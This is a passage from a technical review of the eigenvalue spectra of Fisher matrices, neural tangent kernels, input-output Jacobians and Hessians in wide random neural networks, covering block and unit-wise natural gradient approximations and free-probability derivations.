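The spread is visible in a simulation of tanh networks with ten classes, M = 1,000 and N = 100, where the largest eigenvalues form a long tail instead of a separate group. In *Deterministic Bounds and Random Estimates of Metric Tensors on Neuromanifolds*, Sun (2026) also starts from the Fisher matrix in the low-dimensional space of class probabilities, and uses its spectrum to derive deterministic bounds on the Fisher matrix of the parameters.

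When Karakida and colleagues trained five networks with M = 2,000 and two classes on 100 artificial inputs, the largest eigenvalue of F stayed constant, while that of F_cross fell towards zero. It fell because Q_n vanishes as the predicted probabilities of the correct classes approach one. The theorem's bounds followed the decline when they inserted the current probabilities at each step. The limit on the learning rate is therefore much harder to predict for the cross-entropy than for the squared loss, where 2/λ_max hardly changes in a wide network.

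### One layer at a time

The natural gradient method, which Shun-ichi Amari proposed in 1998, multiplies the gradient by the inverse of the Fisher matrix. This shortens steps in directions where the outputs change a lot and lengthens them where the outputs change little. Inverting a matrix with millions of rows at every step is infeasible, so practical versions keep only some blocks of F, commonly one per layer of weights, and set the rest to zero.

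For the squared loss, the block of layer l has the statistics

m_λ = C q̃₁ˡ q̂₁ˡ⁻¹ / Mₗ,

λ_max = Mₗ₋₁ [(N − 1) q̃₂ˡ q̂₂ˡ⁻¹/N + q̃₁ˡ q̂₁ˡ⁻¹/N].

These contain the same products of order parameters as κ₁ and κ₂, but without the sum over layers. For the ReLU example with M = 1,000, one output and N = 100, they give:

| Layer of weights | Number of weights | Mean eigenvalue | Largest eigenvalue | Other 99 non-zero eigenvalues |
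|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000,000 | 0.001 | 10 | 10 |
| 2 | 1,000,000 | 0.001 | 200 | 8.1 |
| 3 (output) | 1,000 | 1 | 499 | 5.1 |

Karakida and colleagues conclude that the blocks scale with the width just as the full matrix does, and they confirm this in a simulation for the second layer of a tanh network. The first and output layers are exceptions in the table. The first layer has no outlier because different Gaussian inputs have no overlap, and its eigenvalues of 10 are large only because there are few samples. The output layer's mean eigenvalue does not shrink with the width because this layer has only CM weights.

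The three largest eigenvalues add up to 709, the largest eigenvalue of the full matrix, because the dual matrix of F is the sum of the layers' dual matrices and the vector (1, 1, …, 1) is an eigenvector of each of them. If one keeps only the layer blocks of F, the eigenvalues of different blocks do not add, and the largest is 499.

The missing 210 comes from the entries that connect different layers. The block between the second and third layers, for instance, has 10⁹ entries. The part that couples the two layers' mean gradients has a strength of √(200 · 499) ≈ 316, although its entries typically have a magnitude of only about 0.01.

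### One unit at a time

A finer approximation uses one block per unit, containing the unit's incoming weights and its bias. Yann Ollivier's *Riemannian metrics for neural networks I* develops such a unit-wise natural gradient for networks of any shape. With n units, d incoming connections per unit and k outputs, it takes on the order of nd² + ndk operations per input, so it suits networks with few connections per unit.

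Amari, Karakida and Oizumi (2018), in *Fisher Information and Natural Gradient Learning of Random Deep Networks*, gave a theoretical reason for this choice by proving that entries of F connecting parameters of different units are of order 1/√M, while those within a unit's block are of order one. The argument starts at the output layer. Two units in the last hidden layer are connected in F through the sum of the products of their output weights. For a single unit this is a sum of squares, but for two different units the products have random signs and largely cancel.

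The cancellation requires many outputs. The proof assumes that all layers, including the output layer, have width of order M, although the paper's setting also allows a single output. With C outputs, the entries of F between two units in the last hidden layer are smaller than those within a unit by a factor of about √C, whatever the width. With one output, as in the ReLU example, the two kinds of entry are of the same order of magnitude, so F is not close to block diagonal.

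Within a unit's block, the entries follow from a single average. If the unit's input x consists of independent standard Gaussians, the block is proportional to E[φ′(w·x + b)² x*x*ᵀ], where x* is x with an additional 1 for the bias. The slope φ′ depends on x only through its component along w. All directions perpendicular to both w and the bias axis are therefore equivalent, and each has the eigenvalue

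A₀₀ = E[φ′(w·x + b)²].

The remaining two directions, w and the bias, form a 2 × 2 matrix. For a ReLU unit with b = 0, A₀₀ is ½ and this matrix is [0.5, 0.399; 0.399, 0.5], with eigenvalues 0.899 and 0.101. Inverting the whole block, with perhaps a thousand rows, requires only the inverse of this small matrix, which Amari and colleagues give explicitly.

In most networks the explicit inverse is exact only for the first layer, because the outputs of ReLU units have a positive mean. Amari and colleagues therefore recommend residual networks with an additional fixed random matrix after each activation function, which makes the signals Gaussian with mean zero. But this mean is zero only when averaged over random matrices. F averages over inputs with the weights fixed, and for ReLU units that average still differs from zero, so the formula is not exact for these networks either.

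### How negligible entries add up

The blocks may not reproduce the spectrum, despite the theorem about small entries, and Amari and colleagues warn that the inverse of the approximation does not approximate the inverse of F. Many small entries can together spread out a spectrum, as in the Marchenko–Pastur law. In the square linear network with unlimited data and M = 1,000, the entries that link the incoming weights of different hidden units are only about 0.03. Yet they spread the eigenvalues of the first-layer block from 0 to 4, whereas without them all the eigenvalues would be close to 1. Because some eigenvalues are almost zero, the true inverse has huge eigenvalues that the inverse of the approximation lacks.

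In that network the small entries have random signs and only widen the bulk. Small entries produce an outlier only when their signs tend to agree. In the dual matrix of the ReLU example, each parameter contributes the products of its derivatives on pairs of inputs, and these products are positive on average because the gradients share a common direction. A weight in the second layer contributes on average only 0.0002 to the largest eigenvalue, but the 1,000 weights into one hidden unit together contribute 0.2, and the 1,000 units of that layer contribute 200.

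In F, the part belonging to the largest eigenvalue has about 4 × 10¹² entries with a typical size of 0.00035, less than a quarter of the average diagonal entry. The diagonal contributes only about 2 of the 709, and nearly all the rest comes from entries between different parameters, so a diagonal approximation loses the outlier. Unit blocks keep 499 of the 709 in this example, but only because all 1,000 output weights feed into a single output unit.

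### The neural tangent kernel and the choice of scale

Theorists who study the NTK usually write the weights and biases as

Wˡ = σ_w ωˡ/√Mₗ₋₁,  bˡ = σ_b βˡ,

and treat ω and β, whose entries are standard Gaussians, as the parameters. The random network computes the same function as before. Its derivatives change, however, because a step in ω is a much smaller step in W. Each derivative with respect to a weight acquires a factor σ_w/√Mₗ₋₁.

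The NTK then has ακ₁′ on its diagonal and ακ₂′ for each pair of different inputs, with

ακ₁′ = Σₗ (σ_w² q̃₁ˡ q̂₁ˡ⁻¹ + σ_b² q̃₁ˡ),

ακ₂′ = Σₗ (σ_w² q̃₂ˡ q̂₂ˡ⁻¹ + σ_b² q̃₂ˡ).

The biases now matter, since only the derivatives for the weights have shrunk. The largest eigenvalue is

λ_max = α((N − 1)κ₂′ + κ₁′),

which no longer contains the width. The mean of the CN eigenvalues is ακ₁′, again without M. (The published formulas for the mean and the second moment have an additional factor C, which would be correct for an average over N eigenvalues.)

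For the ReLU example, ακ₁′ = 6 and ακ₂′ ≈ 1.37. The largest eigenvalue is 18 with 10 samples, 142 with 100 and 1,376 with 1,000, while the others stay at about 4.6 to leading order.

So the growth of λ_max with M depends on the parameterisation. The eigenvalues of F refer to parameter steps of length one, and a step of length one in ω is not a step of length one in W. In the example, where all widths are equal and there are no biases, changing from W to ω multiplies every eigenvalue of F by σ_w²/M = 0.002. The largest falls from 709 to 1.42, and the limit on the learning rate rises from 0.0028 to 1.41. But a learning rate of 1.41 for ω changes W by the same amount as a rate of 0.0028 for W, so training is identical.

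Under both weight-scaling conventions, the largest eigenvalue is 31 times the others, and this ratio grows with the number of samples. Training therefore fits the average of the labels far sooner than the differences between them. The ratio also makes the NTK hard to invert numerically, and this inverse is needed to predict a trained wide network's output on new inputs. If the widths differ or the network has biases, switching conventions also changes the balance between layers, so the ratio can change.

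Karakida and colleagues also subtracted the mean outputs in ReLU networks with two outputs and N = M. The whole spectrum of the NTK then stayed in a range that did not depend on width or sample size, and it seemed to approach a fixed curve.

### Sensitivity to inputs and hidden signals

The same method works for the derivatives of the outputs with respect to the inputs and hidden signals instead of the parameters. The average outer product of these derivatives measures how strongly the outputs react to the same small disturbance added to the signals for all inputs. Its mean eigenvalue shrinks like 1/M, while its largest stays of order one. In the ReLU example, the mean is 0.002 and the largest is about 3.8. If only the inputs are disturbed, the largest is about 0.62, roughly 300 times the mean. Karakida and colleagues speculate that this direction may be related to adversarial examples, which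 are inputs changed slightly to mislead a network, but they caution against concluding that it is.

### Does natural gradient descent need the full matrix?

Block approximations work well in practice as substitutes for F in natural gradient descent, even though they change the spectrum so much. Karakida and Osawa (2020) explained why in *Understanding Approximate Fisher Information for Fast Convergence of Natural Gradient Descent*, for the limit of infinite width, the squared loss and updates that use all the samples.

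A sufficiently wide network behaves during training like a model that is linear in its parameters. Let J = Bᵀ be the matrix of output gradients at initialisation, with one row per output and sample, and let G be the matrix that takes the place of F. Since G is usually singular, they add a small multiple of the identity before inverting it and then let this damping go to zero. Each update multiplies the vector of prediction errors by

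I − ηJG⁻¹Jᵀ/N.

Ordinary gradient descent corresponds to G = I, and its error patterns decay at different rates. With G = F, the product JG⁻¹Jᵀ/N is the identity, so all errors shrink by the factor 1 − η at each step, and a learning rate of 1 removes them in a single step. Karakida and Osawa showed that several approximations to F make this product a constant multiple a of the identity. With the learning rate η/a, they make the same progress on the training samples as the exact F does with η.

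With layer blocks, each layer of a wide network has enough parameters to fit all the samples by itself, so its block alone would produce the full correction. L layers together overshoot by a factor of L, and dividing the learning rate by L compensates. In an experiment with 100 images of the digits 0 and 7 and ReLU layers of width 4,096, training followed this prediction closely and was faster than ordinary gradient descent at its recommended learning rate of 1/λ_max.

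Keeping more of F does not always help. If the blocks between neighbouring layers are also kept, the result depends on an L × L matrix S that has a 1 for every pair of layers whose block is kept and a 0 elsewhere. The constant a is the sum of the entries of S⁻¹. When L is 2, 5, 8 and so on, S has no inverse and the guarantee fails. As the damping approached zero, training diverged with five layers of weights but approached the theoretical curve with four.

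Karakida and Osawa's theorem assumes that S is positive definite, and they state that this holds for all other depths. For L = 3, however, the eigenvalues of S are 1 and 1 ± √2, and 1 − √2 is negative. Invertibility seems to be enough for the formula, but the formula has the odd implication that, without damping, only the middle layer changes when L = 3, because the row sums of S⁻¹ are 0, 1 and 0. When L = 4, only the first and last layers change.

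K-FAC, which replaces each layer's block with a product of two much smaller matrices, also passes the test. The main proof assumes a network with one output and no biases, and linearly independent inputs. When there are more samples than input dimensions, the inputs need preprocessing.

Even unit blocks are sufficient under similar conditions, if we also make the gradient independence assumption. Each hidden unit can then fit all the samples on which it is active, and a = γM(L − 1). The factor γ is 1 for tanh and ½ for ReLU, because a ReLU unit is active for half of the inputs. In the ReLU example, a is 1,000, so the best learning rate is 0.001. The unit blocks contain only about 1/2,000 of the entries of F.

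In simulations, using only the diagonal of the Fisher matrix gave a smaller ratio between the largest and smallest eigenvalues of JG⁻¹Jᵀ/N than ordinary gradient descent did, but the ratio stayed above 1 even in wide networks. The same was true of Ollivier's quasi-diagonal method, a version of the unit-wise method that needs less computation. Amari and colleagues had regarded their result as justifying the quasi-diagonal method.

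These methods reach zero training error at the same speed, but they end at different parameter values and make different predictions on new inputs. With layer blocks, the trained network's prediction is the average of the predictions from training each layer separately. On 10,000 images of digits or everyday objects, Karakida and Osawa found that exact and approximate methods had comparable test accuracies, and no method was consistently the best.

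## What is the full shape of the Fisher spectrum in a deep network?

Very different spectra can share a mean, a mean square and a largest eigenvalue. The Marchenko–Pastur law for a square matrix spreads the eigenvalues smoothly from 0 to 4, with mean 1 and mean square 2. A matrix with 3/8 of its eigenvalues at 0, 9/16 at 4/3 and 1/16 at 4 has the same three statistics, but its zero eigenvalues make more than a third of its directions exactly flat. The three statistics of Karakida, Akaho and Amari therefore do not determine how long gradient descent takes to reduce the slowest errors.

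Theorists have found full spectral densities for deep networks by narrowing the problem. They have studied the derivatives with respect to the input instead of the parameters, the Fisher matrix for a single input, and centred networks with nearly orthogonal inputs.

### The input–output Jacobian

The input–output Jacobian J contains the derivatives of the last layer's signals with respect to the input. For L layers of width M it is the product

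J = DᴸWᴸ … D²W²D¹W¹,

where Dˡ is the diagonal matrix of the slopes φ′(uˡ). Backpropagation multiplies error signals by the same factors, so the singular values of J show how much it stretches or shrinks them in different directions. Their squares are the eigenvalues of JJᵀ.

The mean of these eigenvalues is χᴸ, where χ = σ_w²E[φ′(u)²] is the factor by which the backward order parameter q̃₁ changes from layer to layer. Gradients explode if χ is above 1 and vanish if it is below 1. In *The Emergence of Spectral Universality in Deep Networks*, Pennington, Schoenholz and Ganguli (2018) studied the full spectrum when χ = 1. They assumed that the matrices of slopes and weights are freely independent and u has the same variance q in every layer.

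For a product of free matrices, the S-transform does the work that the R transform does for a sum. With M(z) = zG(z) − 1 and M⁻¹ for its inverse function, the S-transform is

S(z) = (1 + z)/(z M⁻¹(z)),

and the S-transform of a product is the product of the S-transforms. For JJᵀ it is the L-th power of the S-transform for a single layer. Expanding it gives the variance of the eigenvalues of JJᵀ at χ = 1:

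variance = L(V_φ + V_W).

V_φ is the variance of the squared slopes φ′(u)² divided by their squared mean, and V_W is the same ratio for the eigenvalues of WᵀW. V_W is 1 for Gaussian weights and 0 for orthogonal weights, which are random rotations or reflections times a constant. The ReLU has V_φ = 1, because its squared slope is 0 or 1 with equal probability. A ReLU network with 100 layers and Gaussian weights therefore has a variance of 200 around a mean of 1. Tuning χ keeps the average gradient stable, but gradients still explode in some directions and vanish in most.

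Dynamical isometry is the condition that all singular values of J are equal or close to 1. By the variance formula, a very deep network can meet this condition only if its weights are orthogonal and the slope of its activation function is nearly constant over the range of u. The weights must be orthogonal because any spread in their singular values accumulates with depth. The slope can be kept nearly constant by making q smaller as the network gets deeper, so that LV_φ stays at a fixed value σ₀². For example, the hard tanh is the identity between −1 and 1 and constant outside. With 128 layers and σ₀² = 1/4, about 99.8% of the units must lie in its linear range, so u needs a standard deviation of about 0.32.

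### Two limiting shapes

If L grows while σ₀² stays fixed, the density of JJᵀ approaches a limit that depends on the activation function only through the distribution of its squared slopes at small q. Pennington and colleagues identified two classes that cover many common activation functions.

In piecewise linear functions such as the hard tanh, the slope is exactly 1 for most units and 0 for the rest. If p is the fraction with slope 1, then σ_w² = 1/p, and one layer has the S-transform p(1 + z)/(p + z). Inserting p = 1/(1 + σ₀²/L) and taking the L-th power gives, for large L,

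S(z) = exp(−σ₀²z/(1 + z)).

In smooth functions such as the error function, the slopes all deviate slightly from 1, and the limit is S(z) = exp(−σ₀²z).

For σ₀² = 1/4, both limits have mean 1 and variance 1/4, but they look nothing alike. In the piecewise linear class, three quarters of the singular values equal 1.13, and the others fill the range from 0 to 0.82. In the smooth class, all singular values lie between 0.57 and 1.56. Smooth functions thus keep every direction alive, while piecewise linear ones lose some directions almost completely. (Pennington and colleagues also describe a delta peak at zero in the first class. Its weight is only about σ₀²/L, however, so in the limit the density diverges there without a peak of positive weight.)

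Simulated networks of width 1,000 approached these curves as their depth increased, and those with the error function converged most slowly. Activation functions that look similar can belong to different classes. A ReLU shifted so that it is linear around the origin belongs with the hard tanh, and a smoothed ReLU belongs with the error function. The plain ReLU belongs to neither class, because half of its slopes are zero however small q is.

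These conditions are restrictive. *Transforming Rank* (2026) summarises the literature as showing that nearly linear activation functions achieve approximate isometry but lose expressive power. Functions like |u| achieve perfect isometry, since their squared slope is always 1, but they make the representations of different inputs more alike. This would be a poor trade-off for the Fisher matrix, because |u| has a positive mean and so creates the overlap that produces an outlier.

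The spectrum also depends on the number of outputs. *Correlation flow governs learning at criticality* (2026) derives a Jacobian spectrum whose spread persists at great depth even when χ is tuned to 1. With a fixed number of outputs, however, the variance of the spectrum vanishes, because JJᵀ is then a small matrix and each of its entries is an average over a wide layer.

### The Fisher matrix for a single input

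F combines the gradients of all layers, so the spectrum of J does not determine the spectrum of F. *The Spectrum of Fisher Information of Deep Networks Achieving Dynamical Isometry* (Hayase and Karakida, 2020) works out this combination for one input x and M outputs. All layers have width M, orthogonal weights and no biases. Since N = 1, the dual matrix is M × M, with one row per output. Let Θᴸ be this matrix divided by M.

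Adding a layer to the network changes Θ in two ways. The new weights contribute q̂₁ˡ times the identity, because the derivative of output i with respect to its weight from unit j is the signal hⱼˡ. The contributions of the older weights now pass through the slopes Dˡ and the weights Wˡ⁺¹. Hence

Θˡ⁺¹ = q̂₁ˡ I + Wˡ⁺¹DˡΘˡDˡ(Wˡ⁺¹)ᵀ,  Θ¹ = q̂₁⁰ I.

If Dˡ is free from the weights, this becomes a recursion for densities. Each step combines the density of Θˡ with that of (Dˡ)² by multiplying their S-transforms, then scales the result by σ_w² and shifts it by q̂₁ˡ.

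Three layers of weights allow an explicit solution when the slopes take only one non-zero value, as in ReLU and hard tanh networks. Let p₁ and p₂ be the fractions of units with non-zero slope in the two hidden layers. To keep the numbers simple, suppose that every q̂₁ is 1 and that σ_w² times the non-zero squared slope is also 1. Then

- a fraction 1 − p₂ of the eigenvalues of Θ³ equals 1,
- a fraction p₂ − p₁, if positive, equals 2,
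- a fraction p₁ + p₂ − 1, if positive, equals 3,

and the rest lie in between 2 and 3 with density

√((λ₊ − λ)(λ − λ₋)) / (2π(λ − 2)(3 − λ)),

where λ± = 2 + [√(p₁(1 − p₂)) ± √(p₂(1 − p₁))]². (The published theorem puts the second group at the lowest eigenvalue, but the proof places it here.) The integers count layers. An output direction has eigenvalue 3 if the weights of all three layers can move it equally well, and eigenvalue 1 if inactive units block everything below the output weights. With p₁ = p₂ = 0.9, 80% of the eigenvalues equal 3, 10% equal 1, and the remaining 10% lie between 2 and 2.36.

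The ReLU example can be reused with orthogonal weights and 1,000 outputs. With σ_w² = 2, every q̂₁ is 1 and half of the units are active. Half of the eigenvalues of Θ³ then equal 1, and the other half follow the arcsine law between 3 and 7, which is densest at its two ends. F therefore has 500 eigenvalues equal to 1,000 and another 500 between 3,000 and 7,000. Their mean is 3,000, which equals αMκ₁, the single non-zero eigenvalue of the original network with one input and one output. The order parameters therefore give the correct mean, but they don't describe the sevenfold spread in the eigenvalues when there are as many outputs as units.

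Histograms for networks of width 1,000 matched the predicted densities, including the arcsine case, for which Hayase and Karakida replaced the slopes with independent random matrices.

### Why freeness holds here

Hayase and Karakida had to assume that the slopes are free from the weights, even though the slopes depend on them. In *Asymptotic Freeness of Layerwise Jacobians Caused by Invariance of Multilayer Perceptron*, Collins and Hayase (2021) proved this assumption for orthogonal weights drawn uniformly at random.

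The argument uses the fact that Dˡ depends on Wˡ only through its action on one vector, hˡ⁻¹. If V is a random rotation that fixes hˡ⁻¹ and scrambles all perpendicular directions, replacing Wˡ with WˡV changes neither the network's signals for this input nor the distribution of Wˡ. We can therefore treat Wˡ as freshly drawn in all but one of M directions, and a single direction does not affect the limiting density. The proof covers ReLU, tanh and most other common activation functions, for networks of fixed depth without biases.

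### Growth with depth

Under dynamical isometry, nearly all eigenvalues of Θᴸ concentrate at the largest one, which grows in proportion to the depth. This is because each layer in the recursion adds q̂₁ to every eigenvalue, and an isometric network passes on the lower layers' contributions almost undiminished.

For example, suppose 0.1% of the units in each layer of a hard tanh network are saturated, with χ = 1, L = 100 and the same q̂₁ in every layer. The largest eigenvalue follows the recursion λ → q̂₁ + 1.001λ, which gives about 105q̂₁ after 100 layers. Each of the 99 hidden layers moves at most 0.1% of the eigenvalues away from this value, so at least 90.1% stay there. The singular values of J remain close to 1 in the same network, so isometry prevents gradients from exploding but does not stop the curvature from growing with depth.

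Hayase and Karakida tested the consequence for learning rates. In online gradient descent, which uses one sample per step, the matrix for a single input limits the learning rate. With a loss divided by M and inputs scaled to q̂₁⁰ = 1, the learning rate η must stay below about 2/L. They trained hard tanh networks of many depths on 500 images from Fashion-MNIST and on 500 from CIFAR-10. On both datasets, accuracy collapsed close to the line η = 2/L.

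In deep networks, the test loss still fell at learning rates above the predicted boundary of 2/L, up to about 0.2, although accuracy did not improve. At these learning rates, the eigenvalues had shrunk during training, so the spectrum at initialisation no longer applied. Hayase and Karakida could not explain the second boundary at 0.2.

A related effect of depth appears in linear networks. *Depth, Not Data* (2026) analyses the Fisher part of their Hessian under balanced initialisation, in which neighbouring layers share their singular values. In a simple case, the inputs are uncorrelated with variance one, the hidden layers are narrower than the input and the output, and all non-zero singular values are 1. A change of the network's overall matrix then has eigenvalue L if it connects input and output directions that both pass through the hidden layers. It has eigenvalue 1 if only one of the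 two does, because only the first or the last layer can then produce it. The spectrum therefore splits into groups a factor of L apart, even though the data have no structure.

With N > 1 inputs, the dual matrix has N × N blocks, and Hayase and Karakida's theory describes only the N diagonal blocks. These determine the full matrix's mean eigenvalue but not its largest. In simulations at width 100, the largest eigenvalue followed the single-input prediction when N was small but deviated from it when N was large.

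### Many inputs and a few outputs

With a fixed number of inputs and outputs, the Fisher spectrum of an infinitely wide network has essentially no bulk, however deep the network is. *Revisiting the Neural Tangent Kernel* (2025) studies the infinite-width NTK of ReLU networks without biases, with its diagonal scaled to 1. As depth grows, this matrix tends to ¾I + ¼11ᵀ, where 1 is the vector of ones, so every pair of different inputs has the same entry, ¼. For such a pair, layer k of L contributes about (k/L)³ times as much as it does for a single input, and this factor averages ¼ over all layers.

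All eigenvalues but one are then ¾, and the remaining one is (N + 3)/4. For N = 100, the largest eigenvalue is about 34 times the others, compared with 31 times in the ReLU example with three layers. Depth hardly changes this ratio, but the other 99 eigenvalues now form a spike instead of a curve.

The spectrum becomes a curve when width and number of samples grow together. *Spectra of the Conjugate Kernel and Neural Tangent Kernel* (Fan and Wang, 2020) derives this curve for any fixed depth. The derivation starts from the activation kernel Kˡ, the N × N matrix with entries hˡ(n)·hˡ(m)/Mₗ. Its diagonal and off-diagonal entries are the forward order parameters plus the small random errors that the infinite-width theory omits.

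Hold the outputs of layer l − 1 fixed. Each unit of layer l then produces a random vector of N outputs, one per sample, and different units are independent. For nearly orthogonal inputs and an activation function scaled to mean 0 and mean square 1, the covariance matrix of this vector is close to

(1 − ζ)I + ζKˡ⁻¹,

with ζ = (E[φ′(z)])² as in the theory for one hidden layer. The linear part of φ passes the overlaps on, and the nonlinear part acts like independent noise. Since Kˡ averages over only Mₗ units, it is a noisy estimate of this covariance matrix, just as the Marchenko–Pastur law describes the noisy estimate of an identity matrix.

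The layer recursion therefore has two steps. Replace each eigenvalue x of Kˡ⁻¹ by 1 − ζ + ζx, and call the resulting distribution ν. Then apply the generalised Marchenko–Pastur law with ratio c = N/Mₗ, whose Stieltjes transform solves

G(z) = ∫ dν(x) / (z − x(1 − c + czG(z))).

The first two moments are easy to follow. A mean of 1 stays 1 in both steps. The rescaling multiplies the variance by ζ², and the noise adds c:

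vˡ = ζ²vˡ⁻¹ + c.

In one of Fan and Wang's simulations, 3,000 Gaussian inputs with 1,000 components pass through five hidden layers of width 6,000 with a scaled arctangent activation, for which ζ ≈ 0.956. The eigenvalues of the input kernel K⁰ have variance 3,000/1,000 = 3, and two thirds of them are zero. With c = 3,000/6,000 = 0.5, the variance is 0.914 · 3 + 0.5 ≈ 3.24 after one layer and about 4.0 after five. If the layers were infinitely wide, c would be zero and the variance would fall to 1.9 after five layers. The spectrum is therefore still far from its infinite-width limit when the width is twice the sample size.

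### From activations to the NTK

The NTK combines the kernels of all layers. For L layers of weights and one output, Fan and Wang show that its limiting density is that of

rI + Σₗ ζᴸ⁻¹⁻ˡ Kˡ,  with l from 0 to L − 1,

r = Σⱼ (η′ʲ − ζʲ),  with j from 1 to L − 1,

where η′ = E[φ′(z)²]. Each factor ζ is the share of the overlap that survives one layer of backward derivatives. The kernels of different layers are not free from each other, because each is built from the one below. Fan and Wang therefore track them jointly, with a chain of fixed-point equations that a laptop solves in seconds.

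The term rI shifts the whole density away from zero. In the simulated network, η′ ≈ 1.11 and L = 6, so r is about 2.6 and the mean eigenvalue is about 8. A nonlinear activation function therefore prevents a large group of very slow error patterns, even though two thirds of the eigenvalues of K⁰ alone would be zero. The measured histograms closely matched the computed curves for both kinds of kernel.

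These results also apply to F, because its non-zero eigenvalues are M/N times those of the NTK when all layers have width M, and this ratio is fixed in the proportional limit. Fan and Wang prove that the largest eigenvalue of the NTK stays below a constant. Under their assumptions, F therefore has no outlier eigenvalue that grows with the width in a centred network of any fixed depth, a case that the theorems of Karakida and colleagues had left open.

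Those assumptions require the activation function to average to zero over a Gaussian input and have bounded first and second derivatives, which excludes the ReLU, even when shifted. They restrict the data less. The components of an input may depend on each other, as long as all inputs have nearly the same length, the overlap between any two shrinks faster than N^(−1/4), and the largest eigenvalue of K⁰ stays bounded. A shared mean violates the last two conditions. The theorem also holds for any fixed number of outputs and allows a separate learning rate for each layer.

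Photographs violate the conditions as well. Before comparing the theory with 5,000 CIFAR-10 images, Fan and Wang removed the ten directions in which the images vary most, which produce outliers in the spectrum. The spectra of both kernels then closely matched the predictions in a network with five hidden layers of width 10,000. With the ten directions left in, the kernel of activations still matched, but the NTK did not. Fan and Wang suspect the cause is the formula that combines the layers, which seems to be sensitive to a few large components in the data.

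Training changes these spectra. When Fan and Wang trained a network with three hidden layers of width 800 on 1,000 samples, the bulk of the eigenvalues spread out and large outliers emerged in both the activation kernel and the NTK. A single artificial neuron generated the labels, and the two leading eigenvectors of the trained activation kernel captured 96% of the variance in the labels. In the infinite-width limit, the NTK would have stayed constant during training.

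### As many samples as parameters

In the proportional limit, a network has about M times as many parameters as samples. The nonlinear parts of the gradients have so many dimensions available that they are almost orthogonal for different samples, so their contribution to the NTK reduces to a multiple of the identity. When the number of samples N grows in proportion to the number of parameters, they are no longer almost orthogonal, and the eigenvalues of their contribution spread into a density. Benigni and Paquette derived that density for one hidden layer and one output.

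For odd activation functions and output weights of ±1, the density for unlimited data is a single spike, as described earlier. For other functions, the density has more structure, which depends on a = E[zφ′(z)], a measure of the linear part of the slope φ′. The eigenvalues for unlimited data are then a²χ + b², up to a common scale. Here χ now stands for a random number with a fixed distribution, and b² is the mean square of what remains of φ′ after subtracting its mean and linear part.

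If the hidden layer is as wide as the input, χ is zero with probability ½ and otherwise the sum of two independent draws from the Marchenko–Pastur law between 0 and 4. This is the spectrum of Pennington and Worah's square linear network, and here too a symmetry explains the zeros. For φ(u) = u²/2, a = 1 and b = 0. If all output weights are 1, the network computes half the sum of the squared uᵢ, which does not change when the M hidden units are rotated among themselves. There are M(M − 1)/2 independent rotations, about half the number of weights.

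For φ(u) = ½min(u, 0)², which Benigni and Paquette also simulated, a = ½ and b² ≈ 0.091. Half of the eigenvalues lie at 0.091 and the others spread up to 2.09. Limited data blur this spectrum according to the generalised Marchenko–Pastur law. The plain ReLU is again excluded because its slope jumps at zero.

The output weights contribute a kernel of rank only M. Since N is of order M², this does not affect the limiting density, but it can produce about √N eigenvalues outside the main bulk. Benigni and Paquette call these eigenvalues a "mini-bulk" and leave them for later work.

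### Attention

Transformers mix information between the positions of a text with attention matrices, whose rows contain non-negative weights that add up to one. *Gaussian Equivalence for Self-Attention* (2025) finds that a random attention matrix has one singular value near 1 and a bulk with a deterministic limiting shape. *Gaussian Equivalence for Multi-Head Self-Attention* (2026) extends this to h attention matrices placed side by side, where the largest singular value tends to √h and the others shrink roughly like 1/√n for n positions.

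The reason is similar to the one for the outliers of F. Each row sums to one, so subtracting the uniform average from every row removes a rank-one matrix and leaves a small, random remainder. The leading direction is the vector of ones, as in the dual matrix of a non-centred network. But an attention matrix contains signals rather than parameter gradients, so these results do not give the Fisher spectrum of a transformer directly, though a future calculation of it would need them.

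| Result | Limit taken | Depth | Main assumptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pennington and Worah: density of F | width to infinity, unlimited data, as many outputs as units | one hidden layer | Gaussian weights and inputs, zero-average activation |
| Pennington and colleagues: density of JJᵀ | width to infinity, then depth | any; limiting shapes at infinite depth | freeness, constant signal variance; orthogonal weights for stable limits |
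| Hayase and Karakida: density of F for one input | width to infinity, as many outputs as units | recursion for any depth; explicit for two hidden layers | orthogonal weights, no biases, freeness (proved by Collins and Hayase) |
| *Revisiting the Neural Tangent Kernel*: limiting NTK | width to infinity at fixed N, then depth | infinite | ReLU, no biases |
| Fan and Wang: density of the NTK | width proportional to N | any fixed depth | nearly orthogonal inputs, smooth zero-average activation, fixed number of outputs |
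| Benigni and Paquette: density of the NTK | N proportional to the number of parameters | one hidden layer | independent input components, one output, activation with a continuous slope |

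## What changes when the whole Hessian is studied and not only its Fisher part?

The densities in the previous section describe F and related matrices. The Hessian also contains the residual term S, so H = F + S. Any negative eigenvalues of H come from S, which is not small at a random initialisation.

For one hidden layer, Pennington and Bahri assumed that the eigenvectors of F are randomly oriented relative to those of S. Jacot, Gabriel and Hongler proved that the two matrices act in nearly separate directions in deep networks of very large width.

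### Pennington and Bahri's model

Pennington and Bahri study the Hessian at critical points, where the gradient is zero, including minima and saddle points. Their network has M inputs, M hidden units, M outputs and no biases, and it uses the squared loss. In this part, ε is the loss per output, which is half the mean squared error, so the errors have variance 2ε. The ratio γ is the number of network parameters divided by the number of output values in the training data. With N training examples, γ = 2M²/(MN) = 2M/N.

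They assume that the weights, inputs and errors are independent Gaussian variables, and that F and S are freely independent. In the simplest version of the model, they also replace F with a matrix that follows the Marchenko–Pastur law with mean 1 and ratio γ, and S with one that follows the semicircle law with variance 2ε.

The calculation does not use the fact that the gradient is zero. This matters little for a ReLU network with M outputs, because a zero gradient imposes only about 2M conditions on the M² entries of S that belong to each hidden unit. It would matter much more with a single output, because the gradient with respect to each incoming weight of a hidden unit is then the corresponding entry of S multiplied by the unit's output weight. S is therefore exactly zero at a critical point with non-zero output weights, and H = F.

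### Adding the two laws

The R transform of a spectral density is defined by solving its Stieltjes transform for z:

z = R(G) + 1/G.

For freely independent matrices, the R transforms add. The semicircle law satisfies s²G² − zG + 1 = 0, and dividing by G gives z = s²G + 1/G, so its R transform is s²G. The same step applied to the Marchenko–Pastur equation with mean 1 gives 1/(1 − γG). With s² = 2ε, the Hessian therefore satisfies

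z = 1/G + 1/(1 − γG) + 2εG.

Multiplying out gives a cubic equation:

2εγG³ − (2ε + γz)G² + (z + γ − 1)G − 1 = 0.

For each real z, one solves the cubic and computes the density from the imaginary part of G. If ε = 0, the cubic reduces to the Marchenko–Pastur equation.

To find the lower edge of the spectrum, treat z as a function of G and look for the point where its derivative vanishes on the branch with negative G. As ε grows, the edge moves down, and it reaches zero at the critical loss

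ε_c = [1 − 20γ − 8γ² + (1 + 8γ)^{3/2}]/16.

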